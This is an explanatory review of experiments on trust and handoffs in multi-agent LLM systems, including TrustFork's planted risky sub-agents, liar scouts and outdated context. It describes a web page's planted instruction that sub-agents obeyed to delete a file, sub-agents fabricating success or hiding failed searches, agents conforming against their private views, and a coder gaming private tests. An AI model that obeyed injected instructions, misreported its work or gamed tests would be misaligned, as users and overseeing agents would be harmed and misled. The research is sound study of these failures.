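The test covers 52 kinds of document, including computer code, recipes and music notation, and a perfect editor would score 100%. For each kind, a program compares the content and ignores differences in form. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

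The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. Each edit ran in a new session with no memory of the previous ones, much as if an orchestrator had passed the document through a series of new sub-agents. By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved without loss.

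About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least ten percentage points in a single round trip, while other round trips were almost perfect. A few clean results early in a chain are therefore weak evidence about later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64% after 20. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, and a reader is more likely to overlook a wrong figure than a missing section. The four models tested with tools to edit files and run code scored about six points lower on average than they did without them.

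With this method, a low score shows that damage occurred, but not whether the edit or its reversal caused it. A model that makes only part of the requested change can also score too high, because a smaller change is easier to undo. A language-model judge found such partial edits in about one step in six.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that did not measure whether models completed their tasks or satisfied users. Microsoft also says the simple tool set-up does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but it gives no figures for how much these safeguards help. Newer models may also do better, as scores within the GPT family rose from 15% to 71.5% over 16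 months of releases.

The experiment suggests that an orchestrator can check edits by keeping the original document and comparing it with the version that comes back. If it has only the latest version, it may be unable to tell what earlier edits removed or changed.

### From human readers to orchestrators

A sub-agent's reports to an orchestrator could be more or less reliable than these audits suggest. Sub-agents often get a narrower task than a review of 519 documents, so they have less to skip. Some systems run them on smaller models, but Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more candid about gaps. In the cases that Yang and colleagues classified, the false claim came to light because a user objected, often after trying the software and finding it still broken, whereas an orchestrator may never try the software. Yang and colleagues note that sub-agents' summaries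 raise the same problem without a human reader, and leave it to future research. Fabrication does occur within agent teams, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 16 of 44 failed runs to it.

The audits also measure only how reliable reports are, not how readily a recipient accepts them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested acceptance directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They replaced a main claim in sub-agents' summaries with a false one, and the parent agents passed on the false claim in 40% of cases on average.

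## Experiments on which sub-agent an orchestrator believes

A parent agent that passes on a false claim may have nothing to compare it with. To rule this out, several experiments give an agent conflicting reports and record which one it acts on. Some include an unreliable source that the agent should reject, while others give one member of a group a true fact that the rest should accept.

### One risky sub-agent among four

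*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, from September 2026, introduces a benchmark called TrustFork. In each task, a user asks an orchestrator to do something ordinary, such as free disk space or summarise a web page. The material contains a hidden danger, for example a tool that deletes more than it should. The orchestrator cannot inspect or change files itself, so it must work through four sub-agents. Three of them serve the user. The fourth has a private instruction to ignore security risks, to pursue an attacker's goal, or to seek control of important work by sounding confident.

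The orchestrator sees a roster describing its four sub-agents, and the researchers can change a description without changing the model behind it. The roster can hide the models' names, show them, or swap two of them. It can also label which sub-agents are top-tier models or which belong to the orchestrator's own model family, and these labels can be accurate or reversed. Depending on the consultation rule, the orchestrator must consult exactly two sub-agents, must consult all four, or can choose how many to consult. Seven kinds of roster, three risky instructions and three consultation rules give 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 tasks.

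The researchers ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses. They kept the 27,826 runs (92%) in which the orchestrator consulted the required number of sub-agents.

The main measure covers only runs in which some of the returned evidence contradicts the risky sub-agent's recommendation. Across the 16 systems, the orchestrator still adopted the recommendation or left that sub-agent in charge of the work in an average of 72.0% of those runs.

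| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% | – | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 66.7% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 83.1% |

The same model could score very differently in different harnesses. A higher rate also did not always mean more damage. Under OpenCode, the two Kimi orchestrators had the highest rates but left the least damage.

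### How much the 72% can show

The 72% figure applies to a minority of runs. When the orchestrator chose which sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks in the OpenCode systems contained no evidence against any sub-agent's response. Even when it had to consult all four, 48.8% contained no such evidence.

The paper does not report how many contradicted runs each system had. It lists 760 runs in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, or 2.7% of the total. If the main measure counts the same 760 runs, a rate of 72% implies about 1,060 contradicted runs, or 66 per system on average. Kimi-K2.6's 100% could then be based on a few dozen runs.

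It is also unclear how often the orchestrator knew about the contradiction. In the paper's example of this failure, a web page contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The sub-agent that fetched the page obeyed it, and so did the one assigned to verify the result. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a good summary of the page, without mentioning the missing file. The run's record contradicted the two sub-agents, but the published account does not mention any warning to the orchestrator. If there was none, the orchestrator had no conflicting report to weigh, and its failure was closer to being unable to inspect the work than to choosing the wrong source. The roster in this run also hid every identity, so brand names cannot explain the result.

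A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. Experts also labelled 96 of them, and the judge agreed with the experts in 92.7% of cases on whether a contradicted sub-agent had kept its authority. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. These two figures suggest that a contradicted sub-agent kept its authority in about 15 of the 96 runs. The judge and the experts disagreed on seven, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

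The researchers planted a risky sub-agent in every TrustFork task, so the benchmark measures how orchestrators respond to risky sub-agents, not how often they encounter them. A sub-agent instructed to sound confident may also be more persuasive than one that has made an unintentional mistake. TrustFork does not let orchestrators open files or run tests themselves, though many real orchestrators can.

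### Why safer advice often loses

When the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Orchestrators adopted an unsafe claim in 33.5% of these tasks, about half the rate when they chose which sub-agents to consult (63.8%).

Consulting every sub-agent did much less to stop the risk from spreading, reducing the rate by only five percentage points from 28.6%. One reason may be that the extra reports added support for the dangerous advice as well as opposition to it. Evidence in its favour appeared in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%, and evidence against it in 35.2%, up from 16.2%. Sub-agents that read the same misleading file can all endorse it, so an orchestrator that counts votes may become more confident in a mistake.

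The risk also spread less often when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when the correction came later (56.5%). Once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

### The effect of a label

Reversing the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own family and relatives appeared to be outsiders, raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. The reversal had a smaller effect on how often that response governed the work, which rose from 18.1% of tasks to 25.3%.

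These differences may come partly from what the sub-agents wrote, and not only from their labels. The researchers used four mixes of models for the sub-agents, and in the paper's side-by-side examples the mix changes along with the label.

A simpler experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) does isolate the effect of the label. It gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of cases. This rose to 16.7% when the peers appeared to belong to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they appeared to belong to another. Even meaningless groups called "Blue" and "Green" had an effect. The increase for peers from the same model family was not statistically significant on its own, so the experiment is weaker evidence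 for TrustFork's family result than for the general point that labels matter.

Distrust of outsiders protected the models here only because the outsiders were wrong. Soffer and colleagues note that the models gave outsiders less weight but did not check the facts more carefully.

TrustFork also contains some evidence on which sub-agents can correct a mistake. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a contradiction from one sub-agent of its own family, compared with 3.3% when the contradiction came from another family. But the risky sub-agent was also consulted first much more often in the same-family cases (61.2% against 23.6%), which could explain part of the gap.

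### Three defences

The researchers tested three defences, using only Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hides the sub-agents' identities from the orchestrator. The second keeps the identities visible and proves they are genuine. The third blocks each change to the files until the sub-agent has made a fresh, read-only check. The table shows the harm left at the end of the runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

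| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The paper concludes that hiding identities helps most consistently. Hiding them improved 20 of 24 scores across eight measures and three harnesses, and the orchestrator overlooked fewer security risks in every harness. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three, so noticing risks more often did not reliably prevent harm.

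Proving identities increased final harm in every setting, though by very little under OpenClaw. The researchers' explanation is that proof makes a label more credible without showing whether the advice is sound. Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that describing peers who were wrong as "safety-aligned" raised the rate at which models followed them from 13.3% to 19.6%.

Requiring a check hardly changed final harm, and under OpenCode it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. The design may explain the weak result, because the sub-agent proposing the change also performs the check, and any approved read-only operation unlocks the next change. A risky sub-agent could therefore satisfy the rule by reading a file and then make the change anyway. This is a much weaker safeguard than having the orchestrator or an independent verifier check the environment.

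The harness also limited what any defence could do. A safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even though OpenClaw started every sub-agent the orchestrator requested. In one OpenClaw run, a usage limit cut off the sub-agent inspecting a suspicious package. The orchestrator let another sub-agent install the package anyway and afterwards checked only that the files existed.

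None of the three trials reports the share of contradicted sub-agents that kept their authority, so it is not known whether any defence lowers that share from 72%.

### One liar among four scouts

In TrustFork, the orchestrator usually has to judge a sub-agent within a single task. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives an agent, called the listener, time to learn whom to trust. The listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see and knows only through reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a lie eventually conflicts with an honest report.

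Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once contradictions with two others show that it is the liar. Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on one road is moving at 30 km/h, the liar reports 75, and traffic on the other road is moving at 40. The average for the first road is 45, so "trust everyone" chooses the slower road. "Learn who lies" chooses the faster one once it has identified the liar.

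Newer models came closer to the better strategy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Detection depends on overlap between reports, which an orchestrator often removes when it divides up a task, as in the Lisbon case. The orchestrator could create some overlap by giving two sub-agents the same important question, though this duplicates work.

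The test also had only one liar. The LessWrong post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* points out that several sources could agree on the same false story, and proposes a test with 30 to 50 sources and a growing share of colluding liars. Honest copies of one model could also agree on something false if they share a blind spot, and the "learn who lies" strategy might then exclude the one scout that was right.

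### A fact that only one member knows

Anthropic's second experiment rewards the opposite behaviour. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that the others didn't, which should have led the group to choose the better option. The agents discussed the choice, and then each voted.

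Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in the exchange between agents.

A group can fail this test either because the member with the decisive fact does not mention it or because the others hear it and give it too little weight. Only the second failure is under-trust, and the vote alone does not show which one occurred.

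An earlier benchmark suggests that the first kind of failure is common. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 tasks of this type. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that a town across a bridge has hotels ready and that another town, through a tunnel, offers shelter. Different members know that the river is almost level with the bridge, that a dam is about to release water, that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and that a fire is blocking the truck. Only the combined facts show that the group should go to a third place, a less comfortable school building on a hill.

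Groups of models chose correctly in 30.1% of cases, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once somebody had stated it, but rarely asked what the others knew and settled too early on the evidence they all had. Changing the prompts did not remove the problem, and larger groups did worse, but a structured procedure for exchanging information helped substantially. On three of these tasks, human groups also struggled, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

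Agents may also keep quiet when they disagree. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private views that opposed a group norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. The agents went along with the norm in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Telling agents to be socially aware invites some conformity, so an orchestrator that asks plainly for objections might get more of them.

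### Why general suspicion is no cure

A listener does worse on the scout test if it believes an unreliable source, while a group does worse on the hidden-fact test if it ignores a reliable one. Anthropic argues that a "simple dial" for trust cannot solve both problems, because adjusting trust to fix one makes the other worse.

Suppose an orchestrator receives 100 reports that each contradict what its other sub-agents say. Fifty come from a sub-agent that is wrong and fifty from a specialist that is right. If the orchestrator accepts a share t of all such reports, whoever sends them, then:

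Expected mistakes = 50t + 50(1 − t) = 50

The orchestrator makes 50 mistakes whatever its general level of trust. If it could use past results or outside evidence to tell the two sources apart nine times out of ten, it would make 10. With a different mix of reports, more trust or more suspicion would help, but an orchestrator could still do better by distinguishing between sources.

Li and colleagues' results complicate the argument. If a member never mentions the decisive fact, making the others more trusting will not help, and the group needs a better way to draw out information. But once a member shares the fact, a generally suspicious group would be more likely to reject it, as some orchestrators reject correct search results.

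Reasoning before answering may involve a similar trade-off. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning cut the models' conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. But they cite work by Qu and colleagues in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct majority.

Anthropic concludes that trust has to be conditional, as it is in human institutions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. Reputation also gives people a reason not to deceive, but agents usually have nothing comparable. The TrustFork roster could give a sub-agent's name, tier or family, but not its past errors.

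*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows that some models can use a record of earlier games when deciding whether to check a teammate. In the paper's survival game, each of four agents knows one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or submit the whole password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the same model, and the fourth was a scripted teammate. Chen measured trust by comparing how often a model paid for checks with and without memory of earlier games.

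When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7 checks per game, hardly a change, and did worst in every version of the game. When the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths came from nobody submitting a password and 1% from submitting a wrong one.

The game penalizes delay, so it overstates how much suspicion would hurt a plan with no deadline. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and each condition had only five to ten runs. Still, the result shows how constant checking can itself cause failures.

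The models that used the record did not always use it well. After a teammate failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that teammate. When the two failures were spread out, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as with no history. An orchestrator with this habit could overlook a sub-agent that fails regularly but never twice in a row.

Small models may ignore their peers' track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models the past answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, then reversed the roles at test time. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but the scores mostly changed little. The models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring who gave them. Their judgment still depended on what the peers said, and when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply,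 in one case from 73.0% to 5.4%.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the decision into two steps. The model first saw only the past answers and wrote a profile of each peer's reliability. It then received the new question, the peers' answers and its own profiles. Without extra training, this raised one small model's score on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. Real records are less clear-cut than those in the experiment, where one peer was perfect and the other hopeless, and an orchestrator would still need a separate record for each kind of task.

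Trust can also depend on what a mistake would expose. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites work in which greater trust between agents improved task success but also led them to reveal more than they should. It proposes that the system keep verifying its trust in each agent, be able to revoke that trust, and limit the agent's permissions accordingly.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

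Anthropic's results are the most encouraging. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which a general increase in suspicion would not produce. This suggests that a model can get better at resisting a liar without getting worse at using facts that come from only one member.

TrustFork's results are more mixed. It allows eight comparisons between a developer's frontier model and a less capable or cheaper one in the same harness. The frontier model left less harm in all eight and was better at changing its decisions when new evidence arrived. But in only five of the eight was it less likely to leave a contradicted sub-agent in control. Kimi-K3, a frontier model, left the sub-agent in control in 92.0% of contradicted runs. The small number of such runs may explain some of the reversals, but the results do not support treating a stronger orchestrator as a sufficient safeguard.

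Li and colleagues also did not find that a model's size or its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it worked in a group. The models they tested are older than Mythos 5, so their result cannot rule out the improvement Anthropic saw. TrustFork included no Claude models, and no model was in both sets of tests.

Anthropic writes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". According to the company, all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement is not proof, but they do not reliably act on that knowledge unless prompted.

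If a plan depended on five group decisions as hard as those in the hidden-fact test, and the errors were independent, Mythos 5's 85% success rate would mean at least one wrong decision 56% of the time. Most real decisions are easier, because the shared facts do not usually point to the wrong answer. But an orchestrator may not be able to tell in advance which decisions are hard.

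## Experiments on what is lost or distorted at the handoff

A sub-agent, in turn, has to trust the brief and any other context it gets from the orchestrator, as the hotel agent in the Lisbon case did when it relied on a wrong arrival date. Several experiments measure what happens when this material is outdated, incomplete or incorrect, and what can go wrong when the sub-agent's answer is passed back.

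### Outdated conclusions in a sub-agent's context

A sub-agent forked from its parent inherits the parent's whole conversation, including any conclusion the parent has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether sub-agents follow such outdated conclusions even when they have the evidence to reject them.

In one task, the sub-agent sees a list of purchases and must name the category with the highest total. The answer is dining, at $115 ($50, $25 and $40), against $70 for groceries ($40 and $30). But groceries were ahead before the last two dining purchases arrived, and the parent recorded that conclusion at the time. A fresh start gives the sub-agent only the purchases. A curated handoff gives it the purchases and the parent's corrected conclusion that dining leads. Full context gives it both of these and between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated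 conclusion.

The sub-agent can always add up the purchases itself, so missing evidence cannot explain a wrong answer. A second task involved counting. The table shows the combined results on both tasks for five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. Changes are in percentage points compared with a fresh start.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with a fresh start | Change with curated handoff | Change with full context (32 outdated copies) |
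| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.6 billion | 53% | +29 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | +31 | −19 |
| 4 billion | 82% | +18 | +15 |
| 8 billion | 85% | +15 | +13 |
| 14 billion | 80% | +20 | +20 |

With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7B model did worse than if it had inherited nothing. With four or fewer, it still did better than with a fresh start, because the corrected note helped more than the outdated ones hurt. The three largest models gained from full context however many outdated copies they saw. The smallest model appears unaffected only because the corrected note raised its accuracy by about as much as the outdated copies lowered it. Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable middle range of model sizes a "danger band".

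Task difficulty alone does not explain the larger models' advantage. When the researchers adjusted the counting task until the 1.7B and 4B models both scored about 86% with a fresh start, the smaller model still lost 9 points with full context, while the larger one gained 14. But Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from another family, lost 14 points on a version of the addition task that was hard for it.

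Repetition alone did no harm. When neutral text of the same length replaced the outdated copies, the 1.7B model did much better than with a fresh start. But order mattered in a smaller sample, where the model lost 15 points when the outdated copies came last and gained 14 when they came first. Hu and Ramachandran put them last to imitate a parent agent that keeps restating its latest working notes. In an ordinary conversation, a correction comes after the mistake, so a plain copy may be less dangerous than their main result suggests.

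An incorrect date can also make old information look current. In one case from *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), by the same researchers, an official calendar listed Room B, while an outdated note with a more recent date listed Room A. The model chose Room A.

### Why the larger models resisted

The larger models' resistance depended on the corrected note. When Hu and Ramachandran removed it and left the evidence alongside 32 copies of the outdated note, all four models they tested followed the outdated conclusion most of the time. The 8B model did so in 94% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. When both notes were present, it had apparently been comparing them rather than working out the answer from the evidence.

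This is the more worrying result for cascades, because an orchestrator that has not noticed its own mistake cannot supply a correction. In the Lisbon case, even if the orchestrator had sent the hotel agent the airline page along with the date 8 March, a sub-agent that behaved like these models would probably still have booked the extra night.

The notes in these tests came from templates, so the researchers also ran a version in which a parent model wrote the notes. The parent first saw every purchase except the largest one in the winning category and wrote down running totals. It then received the missing purchase and wrote a corrected note. A sub-agent running on the same model inherited both notes. The 1.7B model lost 17 points with one copy of the outdated note and 43 points with 32 copies, while the 4B and 8B models showed no significant change.

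Parents did not always make the mistake and then correct it. When they did, the 1.7B model lost 26 points with 32 copies, and the two larger models gained 13 and 14. In a separate test, a brief outdated note without the totals did no net harm to any model. A detailed calculation may make an outdated conclusion more persuasive.

### How much curation helps

With 32 outdated copies, curated handoff beat full context by 21 points on average across the four smallest models. It also beat full context by 10 points on questions adapted from MuSiQue and by 7 points on questions from HotpotQA, two public tests that require combining facts from several passages. But on those questions, no model did significantly worse with full context than with a fresh start.

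These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers did the curating and knew which conclusion was outdated, whereas a real system has to detect this itself. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, one memory system often retrieved the relevant old entry when new evidence arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

A simpler policy is to give weak models a fresh start and strong ones the full context, with a cut-off based on fresh-start accuracy. Compared with giving every model the full context, this policy scored 5 points higher on the original tasks but 5 points lower on MuSiQue. Letting the 1.7B model reason before answering did not help either.

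All the models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. *AOrchestra* (2026) offers some evidence that curation also helps larger models. Its system, built around Gemini 3 Flash, has an orchestrator that selects the context for each sub-agent without being told what is outdated. On 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the system solved 48 with selected context, 42 with full context and 43 with only an instruction. A difference of five or six tasks is suggestive at most, and *AOrchestra* did not test outdated conclusions separately from irrelevant material.

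Larger models can also follow outdated information when the software gives them no way to decline. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), frontier models with an incomplete memory never gave a confident wrong answer in free text. When the software required a number, they gave the outdated value 72% to 100% of the time, but they did not do so when they had an option to abstain. An orchestrator that requires a sub-agent to fill in an arrival date should therefore accept "unknown" in that field.

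### What orchestrators leave out of a brief

Curation also requires an orchestrator to know what each sub-agent needs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 33 commercial models. Each model had to divide 7 to 13 pieces of information among two to six sub-agents, giving each sub-agent exactly what its job required. A single omission or unnecessary piece meant failure. The models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%.

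The omissions often involved background that several sub-agents needed. Depending on the role and team structure, models left it out for 12% to 45% of the sub-agents that should have received it. Unnecessary information can also do harm. For instance, a coder that receives the private tests intended for a reviewer can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem, which makes the review much less useful. Sun and colleagues scored only the briefs, so their results do not show how many of these errors would have spoiled the finished work.

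*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) traced one kind of omission to its consequences. In the benchmark, an orchestrator designs a business agent and a sub-agent writes the code, working only from the orchestrator's written instructions. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of the data field that would contain attached files but left it out of the instructions.

In one such build, Claude Opus 4.8 was designing an agent to review contracts. The sub-agent guessed three field names, all wrong, so the finished agent never received the contracts. Across all builds for this task, those with the omission averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

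Stronger models mostly avoided this mistake. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 made it in none of their 18 builds that involved attachments, while GPT-OSS-120B made it in 8 of 18. Srivastava and colleagues propose giving the sub-agent the specification as a file, so that nothing depends on how the orchestrator paraphrases it. (Paraphrase can also weaken a user's restrictions, for example by turning an order to stop into a caveat, a change tested in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026).)

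### Looking up facts through a sub-agent

The orchestrator can also add false information to a brief. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared delegated web searches with searches by a single agent and found many such additions. The questions asked for several independent facts at once: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates or the launch years of products. Half of the test sets covered facts from before the models' training data ended (their knowledge cutoff), and half covered later facts.

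The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, a single agent searched the web. In the other two, an orchestrator without web access could send questions to sub-agents that had it, and saw only their final answers. In one of these, the orchestrator had to delegate every item; in the other, it could answer from memory when it judged that sufficient. The table gives the average accuracy across models and datasets.

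| Set-up | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation made little difference when the model might already know the answer, but it lowered scores by about ten points when the answer was new. The effect varied widely. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89% as a single agent and 35% with forced delegation, while forced delegation raised Qwen3's score on recent products by 25 points.

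A shortage of available searches cannot explain the gap. For five books, a single agent could make ten searches, while an orchestrator could call ten sub-agents with two searches each. The prompts also differed, which may account for part of the gap. The single agent was told to search whenever it did not know an answer, while the sub-agents were told to use their tools "judiciously".

#### False assumptions in the brief

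The book questions listed titles without saying that they were books, so orchestrators often added a type of work or an author's name to the brief. When GPT-5 had to delegate, the type of work it added was correct 93% of the time for older books, but only 6% of the time for books published after its cutoff.

One question's list of titles included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead sent its sub-agent to look up the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, but that was the wrong answer to the user's question. The sub-agent did not have the other titles in the list, so it had no sign that the brief was wrong.

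In another case, the sub-agent did have a reason to question its brief. GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked it for the year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent over-trusted the brief and guessed 1913. The orchestrator over-trusted this reply and gave 1913 as its final answer.

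Correct details added by an orchestrator can help a sub-agent. Naming the author Kristen Ashley, for example, helped one find the right book called *Sebring*. A ban on adding details would therefore not be a good solution. The orchestrator could instead mark them as guesses and include the user's original wording, although Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

#### Failures that nobody reports

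Sub-agents did not always report failed searches to the orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator instructed a sub-agent to find a growth rate on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, but the sub-agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too.

A single agent sees such an error itself and can try another source. When a website refused access, single agents still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items may have differed in difficulty between set-ups, so poor communication may not explain the whole difference.

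#### Orchestrators that doubt correct answers

Some orchestrators trusted a sub-agent too little. A GPT-OSS-120B sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Such open challenges were rare, affecting 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% of those about newer ones. The orchestrator more often sent the same task out again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. Repeating a task can be sensible when the orchestrator cannot see the evidence, so it is not always a sign of under-trust. But here the second answer came from the same model with the same search tool, so it was not an independent check.

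Orchestrators could also rely too much on memory before receiving any report. When delegation was optional, they answered 21% of items without delegating. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, answered from memory that *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021, but found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

### Why instructions were not enough

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the agents' instructions. The first told agents not to repeat equivalent searches. Repeats fell slightly for Qwen3, from 19.4% to 17.7% of consecutive searches, and rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%.

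The second told sub-agents to report any page they could not open. On questions about recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved as a single agent. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, so chance could explain changes of this size. Even if GPT-5's improvement is real, a report that a page is inaccessible does not give the orchestrator another source to try.

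An experiment with newer models also found that better access to evidence helped more than better instructions. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules of any game.

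All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6 Astra lost 19% of what a single agent gained from experience, and the largest loss was 48%. A new agent that received the complete record of earlier games did about as well as one that had played them all, so changing agents did not cause the losses.

Liu then let each agent read the complete record before writing its note, but kept the 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the previous note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Some rules become clear only after several games, so an agent that has seen only one game and a short note cannot work them out.

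Errors in the notes also tended to persist. When a note contained a false statement, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%. However, false statements made up only 4% to 6% of the facts in later notes, and rules that no agent had worked out accounted for more of the loss.

Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This saves space for the agent that receives the summary, but the writer still has to read the record. A system could reserve this step for handoffs where an error would be serious.

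Training may also help more than instructions do. *SearchSwarm* reports that a model trained to delegate scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4% for the original model. But only the trained model had sub-agents to keep its context short, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Nor does it show whether the agents became better at judging each other's work.

### Too much deference and too little

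Hu and Ramachandran found sub-agents that deferred too much, while Stojanovska and colleagues found agents that sometimes deferred too much and sometimes too little. The rates are not comparable, because Hu and Ramachandran planted the outdated conclusions, as TrustFork planted its risky sub-agents, whereas Stojanovska and colleagues observed errors that agents made on their own. Their approach gave them less control over the causes.

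Both kinds of error may involve an agent giving an earlier claim more weight than better evidence. The small Qwen3 models kept to an outdated conclusion although they could have worked out the right answer. The sub-agent looking for *The Calamity Club* kept to its brief despite the search results, and the orchestrator that rejected 2016 kept to its own memory despite the report. A general instruction to trust other agents less might have helped in the first two cases but not the third. Anthropic found the same difficulty with its scouts.

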